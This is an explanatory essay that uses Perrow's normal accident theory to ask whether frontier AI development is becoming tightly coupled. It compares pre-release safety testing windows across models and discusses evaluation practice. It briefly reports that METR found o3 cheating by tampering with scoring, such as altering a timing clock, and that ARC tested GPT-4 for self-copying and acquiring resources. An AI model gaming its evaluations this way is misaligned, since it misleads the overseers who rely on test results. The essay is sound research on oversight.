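# Is AI development becoming more tightly coupled? Faster releases, silent updates and training on live use

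## What is tight coupling, and why was AI training thought to lack it?

A process is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. The term comes from engineering. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made it half of his theory of industrial accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which deals with technologies such as nuclear power and chemical plants. He argued that some of these technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in unplanned ways and events move too fast for people to correct. In a loosely coupled process, people can delay, reorder or substitute steps, and can contain a fault while it is still small.

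The training of large AI models looked complex in Perrow's sense but loosely coupled. Nobody can predict everything a trained model will do from the billions of numbers inside it. But weeks or months passed between training a model, testing it and releasing it to the public, so developers had time to find and correct faults. Whether this is still true depends partly on evidence about release schedules, tests and updates, and partly on what counts as coupling, which Perrow defined more precisely than everyday usage does.

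### Component failures and system accidents

*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry in which Perrow sums up his theory, starts from the premise that nothing people make is perfect. Faults may lie in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings, so engineers add alarms, reserves and backup devices. Most of the accidents that still happen are component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an order that the designers anticipated. In a system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident, several failures, each perhaps trivial on its own, interact in a way nobody foresaw. "Normal" means only that the possibility of such accidents is inherent in the system, and they can be very rare.

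Safety analysts can catch many component failures by asking how each part might break, but combinations of failures are harder to catch. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, notes in a survey of accident theories that three or four failures can combine in far more ways than there are components. A plant with 100 components has 100 single failures to consider, but 161,700 possible sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four.

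Perrow's model case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to *Book Review*, a commentary on his 1984 book for an Ohio University course, two pumps in the secondary cooling circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Heat and pressure rose in the reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. Its light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. The valve let out 32,000 gallons of cooling water over 140 minutes. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds.

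Perrow notes that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. When all four happened together, the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency injection of water, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. The rest might have melted too, but about two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong.

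System accidents on this scale are rare. American nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. The *Book Review* cites Perrow's estimate that about a tenth of these events were accidents rather than minor incidents, and that 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, hardly any of which can have hurt anyone. A system accident becomes a catastrophe only when other conditions are also present.

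### The marks of tight coupling

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect one another in ways its operators did not plan and cannot easily see. Perrow's signs of it include parts that sit close together, one part that serves several subsystems, feedback loops, instruments that give only indirect information, and processes that nobody fully understands. A chemical plant, for example, may save fuel by using waste heat from one process to warm another. If the heat exchanger fails, it upsets both processes at once, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. An assembly line, by contrast, has mostly linear interactions, so when a breakdown in the middle stops the line, everyone can see where and why.

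Coupling is a separate property. It describes how directly and how fast a change in one part of a system reaches the next, and what people can do in between. A tightly coupled system has, in Perrow's words, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The *Book Review* defines fast and slow relative to the time people need to think.

Perrow lists six features of tight coupling, each with a counterpart in loosely coupled systems. Most of the examples in the table come from the course commentary, and the rest come from Perrow.

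| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Not possible: a chemical reaction goes on at its own pace | Possible: half-finished goods can sit in store |
| Order of steps | Fixed: an advanced course presupposes the introductory ones | Variable: students take general courses in almost any order |
| Methods | Only one: a dam can produce power in few other ways | Several: a carmaker can contract out a part or change the material |
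| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little: everything must go right or the whole process stops | Some: a plant can run below standard for a while and reject the bad pieces |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that somebody designed in | Others happen to be at hand |
| Substitutes | Few, and designed in | Happen to be at hand: another teacher takes the class |

Other writers tend to single out the first row. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a short notice of the book on a US government patient safety website, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain time once they begin. Many health care organisations are complex, but by that standard only hospitals are tightly coupled.

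For AI, the last two rows matter more. Tightly coupled systems can have many buffers, as a nuclear plant does, but Perrow argued that engineers have to design all of them in advance, so they help against the failures the engineers had in mind. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island were one such buffer, and they achieved nothing while the valves in front of them stayed shut. Loosely coupled systems also have buffers that nobody planned, such as spare time, an available colleague or a stock of old parts. People can improvise with these when a failure occurs that no one imagined.

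Accidental buffers like these are easy to lose because they aren't in anyone's safety plan. SINTEF, which defines tight coupling as the absence of "natural" buffers, gives just-in-time production as an example. A company that keeps few parts in stock saves on storage but becomes more vulnerable when a link in the supply chain breaks, even though its old stockroom may never have been meant for safety. Designers may not replace a buffer that is lost this way. According to the *Book Review*, designers of loosely coupled systems have often more than cancelled out their advantage by leaving out even simple and obvious safety features. Such a system can manage without those features while its accidental buffers last.

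A system can also have reserves that it can't use. In November 2004, gas escaped from a damaged well beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, and came up through the sea around it. The crew needed drilling mud and the main power supply to control the well. But the main power was off because it might have ignited the gas, and a ship bringing more mud might have ignited it too. SINTEF takes the case as evidence that complexity and coupling may change more than Perrow implied, since a platform that seemed only moderately complex became far more complex within hours.

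Most of the relevant buffers in AI model development are temporal. A temporal buffer is time between two development steps in which a company can find and correct a fault before it has effects. These buffers can be planned or accidental. A company may set aside a month for safety tests, or a month may pass because the computers that will run the model are not ready. Testers can use either month, but only the planned one has someone to defend it when the schedule gets tight.

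### Where universities and research firms stand

Perrow drew complexity and coupling as the two axes of a chart because they vary independently. Here is a simplified version, with some of the systems he placed in each quarter.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies |

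Only the upper right quarter is prone to system accidents. A dam is dangerous, and when one part fails it takes others with it, but engineers understand how this happens, so Perrow counts such an accident as a component failure. Systems in the lower right quarter have many unforeseen interactions, but also time to deal with them. Perrow's example is the university. Another teacher can fill in for an absent one, deans can be replaced, the administration can delay or retract a mistaken decision, and students have several routes through the material. Academics even welcome unexpected interactions, because some turn into new ideas. Research and development firms are close by on the chart, presumably because a failed experiment can usually wait until somebody has worked out why it failed.

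Systems can move on the chart. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow flight lanes became feasible, and Perrow thinks that almost all systems that began in the dangerous quarter have since become more linear, more loosely coupled or both. Systems also face pressure to become more tightly coupled, since economical operation and high throughput can require it. For systems that stay in the dangerous quarter and could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended redesign, a sharp reduction in scale or abandonment. He based this advice on his argument that complexity requires local control and tight coupling requires central control, and that no organisation can fully combine the two.

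### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its developer builds it in stages, and what happens between the stages matters as much to the question of coupling as the stages themselves.

Pretraining comes first. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds it enormous amounts of text, and often images and computer code, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised processors. During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which developers can later test, deploy or restore. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

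Post-training turns the model into a usable product. Developers typically train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another AI model, or a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. Many of a model's habits come from this stage, including unwanted ones that happened to score well.

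Next, staff and sometimes outside testers evaluate the model by measuring what it can do, looking for dangerous abilities and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. Meanwhile, employees may use it in their own work, for example to write software. This can reveal faults that no test covered, but it also means that the model affects the world before its release. The developer then releases the model to the public through an app or to other companies through a programming interface, often starting with a small group. After release, the developer updates the model with new filters, changed instructions and further post-training, and eventually releases a successor.

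Developers could wait between any of these stages. A checkpoint from pretraining is a file, so post-training can begin on it the next day or the next quarter. The weights didn't change after post-training, so testers examined the same model that users would later get. If they found a problem, the developer could train again, restrict the product or drop it. The next model came months after release, so users' complaints had time to reach the people preparing it.

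By Perrow's criteria, this process is loosely coupled in almost every respect. It differs most from a reactor in its tolerance for delay. A reactor core gives off heat for days after the operators stop the chain reaction, so cooling cannot wait, whereas a stopped training run does nothing further and its saved weights do not degrade. The order of steps can vary, since testers can examine an early checkpoint or go back to an older one. A developer who dislikes the outcome can try other methods by changing the data, the scoring or the amount of training. The previous model, which users already know, is nearly always available as a substitute.

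It is hard to establish how much of the waiting was for safety. Some of it was deliberate, as when a company reserved time for testers. A good part plausibly had other causes, such as a shortage of processors, unfinished product work or a launch date chosen for marketing reasons. In Perrow's terms, that part was fortuitous. Placing AI training among loosely coupled systems is also an inference, not a measurement. It is based on the stages themselves and on the position of research firms on a chart that is four decades old. It also doesn't hold within a single training run, where each adjustment of the weights automatically follows the last.

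### How the theory came to AI

Perrow's encyclopedia entry ends its list of possible new sources of risk with software failures. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas was early to apply Perrow's theory to AI. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), he argued that many AI applications meet both of Perrow's conditions, and that some are even more tightly coupled than a nuclear reactor because they make and carry out decisions so fast. He had in mind algorithms that trade on stock markets, operate in computer networks or fight on battlefields, where a human supervisor may be too slow to halt an error. He made an exception for cases where human institutions slow things down. A biased program that advises on prison sentences does harm, but courts act on its advice at their own speed, which in principle leaves time to spot errors.

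*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) likewise used the theory to assess AI systems in operation. It also drew on high reliability theory, which tries to explain why some hazardous organisations go for long periods without a major accident. Chan (2021) connected normal accidents to AI in a workshop paper on loss of control. Later writers took from that paper the point that models can perform badly on data unlike their training data, with unwanted results when people apply them to real cases.

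The clearest use of the chart itself is in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), by the language technology researchers Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy. They added two points to it, placing "current AI" with the universities in the complex and loosely coupled quarter, and "future AI models" with the nuclear plants in the complex and tightly coupled quarter. They rated current AI as complex because their example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters, and because machine translation had moved from a chain of separate steps, each with its own checks, to a single network with no checks along the way. They rated its coupling as loose because few systems at the time fed the output of one model into another. They expected this to change as companies connected language models to cars, payment services and other software.

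These two points are judgements, and the essay's own examples don't quite fit the first. In one, children used a voice assistant to order toys without their parents' knowledge, so speech recognition, shop and credit card were already connected with nobody in between. Maas had called many applications tightly coupled five years earlier. The disagreement is probably less about facts than about which systems each was describing, fast automated ones in Maas's case and language tools in the essay's. The essay also reflects when it was written, since the journal received it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

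Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. But Perrow himself denied that it was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. By his standard, we would need to know how the failures in an AI disaster combined before saying that it confirmed his theory.

In these works, coupling mainly means a connection between systems in use, where one program's output becomes another's input or triggers an action in the world. The steps of development can also be coupled, so that a fault in the training data or the scoring passes into the weights, through the tests into a product, and perhaps from the product into the training of the next model. The early literature barely discusses this second kind. Maas remarks that developers with a tight deadline may find it inconvenient to report small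 anomalies, but he treats this as a problem of incentives. Bianchi and colleagues mention in one sentence that some systems use one model's output as the reward for training another. If the scoring model tends to reward confident wrong answers, the new model will learn to give more of them, and if the same scoring model also helps with the tests, they may not catch the problem.

The remedies Bianchi and colleagues suggest apply to AI training better than their examples do. For a car that takes spoken orders, they suggest a screen where the user confirms an order before the car acts on it, which adds a buffer of a few seconds. A pause for review between training and release provides a similar buffer of several weeks.

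How tightly a process is coupled depends on its slack, which is the time available before a fault does harm minus the time needed to detect, understand and correct it. AI development can therefore be tightly coupled even though a hurried developer still takes days to get from training to release, while an error passes between trading programs in a fraction of a second. Suppose a fault takes three weeks to find and repair. A developer who releases eight weeks after training has five weeks of slack, but one who releases after two weeks is a week short, and users encounter the fault before the repair is ready.

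## How can one tell whether coupling is tightening?

Calling a process tightly coupled is easier than proving it. SINTEF lists two common complaints about Perrow's theory: the concept of tight coupling is so vague that the theory may be untestable, and a company can hardly monitor its risk of a major accident using attributes that nobody knows how to measure.

Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have placed systems on his chart by working backwards. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes him as saying that their coupling may have been "inferred from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". For example, if air traffic control causes few accidents, one assumes that it can't be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looks for evidence of that. He saw no way to rule this out, because he had developed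 his scheme from the same systems he was classifying. A proper test would need other systems and more rigorous concepts.

If people call a system tightly coupled because it has had system accidents, those accidents can't also be evidence that tight coupling leads to them. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI by calling a developer's process tightly coupled after a bad incident and loosely coupled after a successful pause. Observers can avoid this by deciding in advance which features of the process to look at, rather than judging it by its accident record.

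Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues similarly propose classifying systems by the features that engineers gave them, whereas Perrow placed whole industries at a single point on his chart. For instance, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and her colleagues say spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also object that accident rates don't follow his chart, which challenges the truth of his theory more than the possibility of measuring coupling. For AI, their approach means examining one developer's route from a finished checkpoint to a release rather than "current AI" as a whole.

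A trend in coupling is easier to establish than a position on Perrow's chart, for which he had to compare systems as different as dams and universities. To find out whether a process has tightened, one compares it with its own past, which requires a consistent measure but no agreed border between loose and tight coupling.

### Four kinds of coupling

Leveson and colleagues criticise Perrow for lumping together several kinds of coupling that engineers distinguish. They name time, control, data and structural coupling but do not define them. The definitions and examples below are one way to apply the terms to model development.

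Two steps have time coupling if one must follow the other within a set period. For example, if a company announces a launch date before testing begins, each day of delay in training leaves one less day for testing. Two steps have control coupling if the outcome of one determines what happens in the next. For example, an evaluation gate is a test that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage, and it creates control coupling if a passing score starts the release automatically, without human approval.

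Data coupling means the output of one step becomes the input of another, as when a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers. Any false claims in those answers may carry over to the new model. Structural coupling means steps or products share a part. If a chatbot, a coding tool and a customer service program all run on the same model, a fault in that model affects all three, and any correction has to work for all of them.

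These kinds of coupling can change independently, so release dates alone would miss some problems. For example, a developer who adds a month before release loosens the time coupling, but the extra month helps little if the tests contain the same errors as the training data. Automatic approval may save only an hour, but it removes the only point at which someone could have objected.

Air traffic control shows how engineers can loosen coupling on purpose. Researchers who study high reliability organisations had cited it against Perrow, as a complex and tightly coupled system that runs very safely. Leveson and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors that don't interact, and each flight into phases such as take-off, cruising and arrival. An aircraft passes from one sector to the next through a limited and controlled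 handover. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone, and different types of operation use separate parts of the airspace.

This argument is better evidence than Perrow's placements. It too starts from a system known to be safe, which might suggest the same circularity, but anyone can check the sectors, handovers and distances without knowing how many accidents there have been.

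Keeping aircraft farther apart leaves more time to respond, but fewer of them fit into the same airspace. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a later version of the argument, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) say that simpler, decoupled designs can usually reach the same basic goals as tightly coupled ones. Designers then have to choose how much efficiency to give up for how much safety. A developer who leaves two weeks between the last test and the launch is making this kind of choice, and can reverse it when a competitor announces a new model.

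### How coupling changes under load

Coupling can tighten even if designers change nothing. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick made this point about the deadliest accident in aviation history. On 27 March 1977 a bomb attack closed the airport at Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, and controllers diverted two Boeing 747s, one KLM and one Pan Am, to nearby Tenerife. The airport there was crowded and its runway was narrow for 747s. The KLM crew was close to its strict duty-time limits, radio messages were garbled, and cloud drifted across the airfield. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while the Pan Am aircraft, which had missed its turn-off, was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people.

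These difficulties were all ordinary. In *The Vulnerable System* (1990), Weick argued that cockpit, cabin and control tower became more dependent on one another as the delay grew, while stress narrowed the crew's attention. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, but he could not prevail against a senior captain in a hurry. SINTEF adds that the airport must have been more complex and more tightly coupled than on an ordinary day, at least for the controllers, though its layout was the same. Weick reconstructed a single case from transcripts and reports, so he argued for the mechanism but did not measure it.

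In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) turned his analysis into a mathematical model. Interruptions arrive at a varying rate and pile up until somebody deals with them. Each one has a known solution but takes some thought. A growing pile causes stress, which at first makes people work faster and later makes them work more slowly. The model therefore has a tipping point. People can catch up after a busy spell if the pile stays below that point, but beyond it they fall behind, and the growing pile adds stress that slows them further.

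In one simulation, interruptions arrived at an average rate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the organisation coped. In another, the average was the same but the standard deviation was 2. A surge after about an hour pushed the organisation past the tipping point, and it collapsed within minutes. As people's normal workload approached the most they could handle, the distance to the tipping point shrank to nothing, and the slightest disturbance was enough to cause a collapse.

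Rudolph and Repenning built their model from case studies, starting with Weick's, so it can't independently confirm his conclusions. Its result also depends on the assumption that mounting stress eventually lowers performance. If that is also true of people who investigate faults in AI models, a team that comfortably handles one serious fault a week may fail when four turn up in the week before a launch, even if the official schedule hasn't changed.

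Coupling can also tighten over years as managers remove waste, as with just-in-time production. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) write in *Going solid* that most healthcare systems were once loosely coupled and could absorb short surges in demand. They say modern management techniques and information systems then helped hospitals reduce inefficiency, but one side effect was the loss of the buffers that had absorbed those surges.

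### From measuring complexity to measuring time

The most direct attempt to turn Perrow's theory into engineering measures came from mine safety. Computer-controlled mining machines had sometimes moved unexpectedly and injured or killed people. John Sammarco, an electrical engineer at a US government research institute, wanted designers to recognise dangerous complexity before anyone built the machine. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) tested the idea on a harmless system that controls office lights.

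Sammarco drew the system's requirements as a network in which arrows connect each variable to those that depend on it, then calculated 15 measures of its structure. One was the number of independent paths through the network, which is 1 for a simple chain and rises as branches and loops appear. Others counted the arrows that enter or leave a variable. Thirty-two volunteers operated a simulated version of the system, each using a more complex and a simpler variant for three sets of tasks, and rated how predictable, observable and usable it was. Sammarco discarded the answers of four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks even though observers noted that they were struggling.

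Five of the 15 measures correlated with people's ratings, and the more complex variant scored worse on all three ratings. The difference was largest for predictability, where the complex variant's median was about 2.5 out of 5 and the simpler one's was between 4.4 and 5. Sammarco called his aim "partially realized" because he had tested one system on a fairly uniform group of people, most of them in technical jobs. He also measured people's impressions of a lighting system rather than accidents.

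Sammarco's results suggest that at least some of Perrow's vocabulary can be made exact. But he counted 13 attributes in the theory and measured only three (interconnections, shared connections and multiple controls), all of which concern complexity. Wolf's earlier index for oil refineries, the only previous attempt he knew of, also measured complexity. Neither method measures how long people have to act, which is what a measure of coupling in AI development needs most.

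The slack measure introduced earlier can fill this gap. It is a working measure adopted here, and it comes from neither Perrow nor his critics:

slack = time available − (time to detect + time to understand + time to correct)

The time available is the time between when a fault arises and when it would first do harm. The table shows the formula applied to three successive models from an imaginary developer. All numbers are invented and are in days. For simplicity, the fault is present when testing starts and does no harm until release.

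| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | 56 | 28 | 56 |
| Time to detect the fault | 28 | 5 | 30 |
| Time to understand it | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Time to correct it | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| **Slack** | **4** | **10** | **−4** |

Between the first and second models, the developer halves the test period, but new automated tests find the fault in 5 days instead of 28, and staff trace and repair it faster. Slack therefore rises from 4 days to 10. The process has become less tightly coupled, although the shorter schedule alone would suggest the opposite.

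The opposite happens with the third model. The developer returns to a 56-day test period, which looks more cautious, but slack falls to minus 4 days. This model carries out tasks that last for days, and its fault appears only late in a long task, so testers need 30 days to find it and another 16 to work out its cause. Users therefore encounter the fault before the correction is ready.

An average over all faults can mislead because slack differs between kinds of fault. A developer may have plenty of time to deal with crashes and none to deal with subtly bad medical advice. Detection times are also recorded only for faults that somebody has found. If new tests find easy faults quickly but miss the hard ones, the average detection time falls while the most dangerous faults stay in the model.

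The time needed also depends on how busy people are, as at Tenerife, so a measurement from a quiet month will overstate the slack in a launch week. The formula also doesn't fully separate Perrow's two axes, because complexity makes faults harder to understand and so reduces slack even if the schedule stays the same. It is therefore better to report the four times separately than to give only the result.

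### Signs to look for in AI development

Outsiders rarely know all four times. They can work out release intervals from public announcements, but often only the developer knows when a fault first had an effect or how long a correction took. The table therefore gives at least one observable sign for each of Perrow's six marks of tight coupling. The pairings are a matter of judgement, and some signs would fit more than one mark.

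| Perrow's mark | What to observe | Coupling is probably tightening if |
|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | Ability to pause: how quickly a developer can stop training, testing or use, and for how long | Stops take longer to carry out or are harder to sustain |
| Fixed order of steps | Release interval: the time between one model release and the next by the same developer | The next model is out before reports of faults in the last one can influence it |
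| Only one method | Ways to correct a fault, such as retraining, filtering or restricting access | Fewer of them work in the time available |
| Little slack | Access window: how long an evaluator can test a model before its release | The window shrinks faster than the time that tests require |
| Only designed-in buffers | Detection lag: the time between a fault's first effect and its discovery by the developer | The lag grows, or planned tests miss faults that users later find by chance |
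| Few substitutes | Rollback time: how long it takes to replace a deployed model with an earlier version | Replacement takes longer, or no suitable earlier version remains |

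## Has the time between finishing a model and releasing it shrunk?

People who say the time has shrunk usually compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023 after about six months of safety work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days with a newer model, o3. These figures measure different things, the length of the safety work and the time testers had, so they don't establish that the gap nearly vanished in two years.

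The full buffer is the time from the end of training to release. The access window is the time outside evaluators have with the model before release, and testing time is the number of days on which people actually run tests. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, gives outside evaluators access on 1 March and releases it on 1 April. If the evaluators spend only ten days testing it, someone could truthfully report its testing period as three months, one month or ten days.

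### What GPT-4's six months contained

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on the model's tests and risks that the company published with the release. Also in August, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. More than 50 experts eventually took part.

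OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", so the model kept changing during that time. Fortune (2023) described the same months as fine-tuning for safety and ease of use, which is a form of post-training. The outside experts worked with early versions and later with versions that had some of the safeguards. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, days before the release, although they had tested similar versions earlier.

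The Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, tested early versions of GPT-4 but never saw the final one. It checked whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources without human help, and found the early versions ineffective at this. They had been held back partly by weaknesses in handling long texts and solving problems, and the version OpenAI released was better at both. OpenAI acknowledged that no one could make a reliable judgement until the centre had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning.

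The August 2022 version of GPT-4 was therefore finished about seven months before the release, but the version the public received may have been finished just days before it.

### The dates on record

Developers rarely publish when training ended, so for most later models only access and testing can be compared. Many of the dates below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and checked only in places. OpenAI's system cards confirm the entries for GPT-4, o1-preview and o3. The other entries are based on the passages that miclchen quotes.

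Among the evaluators in the table, METR is a research nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio works on biological risks. UK AISI and US CAISI are government bodies that test AI models.

| Model and release | Outside access before release | Reported testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited from August 2022, length of access undisclosed | Six months of safety work, including changes to the model | OpenAI |
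| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red teamers: about 10 weeks, inferred from the dates | Undisclosed | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR: an early version from 26 August, o1-preview itself from 3 September | METR: 14 days and 6 days | OpenAI (2024) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Undisclosed | METR: most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | Undisclosed | miclchen |
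| o3, April 2025 | Undisclosed | METR: 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR: first checkpoint 28 days before release | METR: three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI: 7 days | UK AISI and Apollo: less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR: first checkpoint on 4 November | METR: two weeks | miclchen |
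| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US CAISI: one week | UK AISI: 8 days; US CAISI: at least 2–3 days of red teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI: 3 working days; US CAISI: one week; Apollo: less than 12 days | Undisclosed | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Undisclosed | SecureBio: 8 days | miclchen |

These figures are approximate. For o3, OpenAI said METR's work took 15 days, while METR said the same project took three weeks. They may have counted from different days. A gap of less than a week between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

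The answer also depends on which outside testers are counted. OpenAI's red teamers had versions of the o1 models from early August 2024, five or six weeks before the release, while METR had six days with o1-preview itself. Testing time appears to have fallen sharply since GPT-4 if one counts METR's access, but to have changed little if one counts the red teamers'.

Testing windows have been short since 2024 but have not steadily shrunk, judging by the time the same evaluator had with the same developer's models. METR's time with OpenAI's main models grew from one or two weeks for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's Claude models was about a week in September 2025, eight days in November and three working days the following February. The apparent decline depends on the single short window in February. Any large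 drop must have come between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, but GPT-4 is the only model for which OpenAI described the whole period of safety work rather than one evaluator's share of it.

The evidence for the summer of 2026 is testimony rather than dates. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said they had to share one access point with other testers, and that its usage cap kept them from running large evaluations in the time they had. The table would list a week of such access as seven days, the same as a week of unrestricted access, even though it allows less testing.

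The list is also a poor sample. It has 13 entries, including one for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outsiders tested for "a number of weeks", and none for Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. miclchen left out every model for which nobody had published a duration, and warns that the rest may not represent the industry. The bias could go either way. Developers who are generous with access have more reason to mention it, while evaluators have more reason to publish a duration when they think it was too short. The dates can show that some major models were released after a particular outside group had tested them for a week or less, but they can't give an industry average and reveal little about how long developers' own staff spent testing.

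### Days instead of months

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the *Financial Times* report, which covered testing by both OpenAI and outsiders. People involved in the tests said they had a few days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

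They made two further complaints about the content of the tests. OpenAI had promised to test for dangerous uses by fine-tuning models for them, for example on biological questions, because a model may have abilities that it doesn't show until it is trained to use them. According to the report, OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. A former member of its technical staff also objected that the company tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model, so it released a different version from the one that had passed the tests.

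OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No common standard required the special fine-tuning. OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The o3 system card supports part of this reply. OpenAI writes that it ran evaluations throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it was considering for release. Outside assessors received both early checkpoints and these release candidates. If the testers who spoke to the newspaper meant the final round, "days" may be accurate but leave out most of the testing. The six months for GPT-4 covered everything from research to retraining. A fair comparison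 would need either the total time for o3 or the time for GPT-4's final round, which may also have been only days.

OpenAI's claim about checkpoints is weaker, because its own results for an earlier model contradict it. OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview and the final one, both with safeguards, on computer security exercises. The near-final version solved 26.7 per cent of the high school level exercises, and the final one solved 43 per cent. On professional exercises, the score rose from 2.5 to 7.3 per cent. Neither version came close to OpenAI's threshold for medium risk, so the difference didn't affect the decision, but it could have for a model nearer the threshold. For o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI decided that red-teaming results from a near-final checkpoint remained valid because the later changes were small. That may well have been right, but OpenAI was judging its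 own model.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR described its evaluation of o3 as rushed compared with that of o1, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of all attempts, by tampering with the scoring instead of doing the task. In one exercise, where the model had to make a program run faster, it cheated successfully in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by changing the clock that timed the program. Two or three weeks were enough to find a fault this frequent. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but said it might have missed such behaviour, because finding it probably requires access to the model's internal reasoning.

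### How much time do the tests need?

A one-week window is a problem only if the tests take longer than a week. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, states, as quoted by miclchen, that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A separate standard, AEF-1, uses the same number for substantially new systems.

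METR's access to GPT-5 reached exactly 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, if counted from the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 through the day before release, but its active work took about three weeks, or 15 business days. UK AISI had five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three with Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them weekdays.

These shortfalls don't prove that anyone broke the Code. Its 20-day figure applies to evaluation in general, and a developer's own staff may start weeks before the outsiders do. The Code also allows exceptions, and several of the models in the table came out before it existed. But if a careful evaluation takes roughly 20 days, most of the outside evaluators in the table had to leave something out.

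The developers have their own, lower estimate. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment:

- **Comparison with an earlier model.** Staff run mostly automated tests and check whether the new model is more capable than one they have already judged safe. This takes days.
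- **Search for bottlenecks.** Experts ask which skill a would-be attacker lacks, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies it. For models near a threshold of concern, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying.
- **Simulation of a threat.** For example, beginners try to carry out the steps of an attack with harmless substitutes, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and thinks they may not be feasible for every model.

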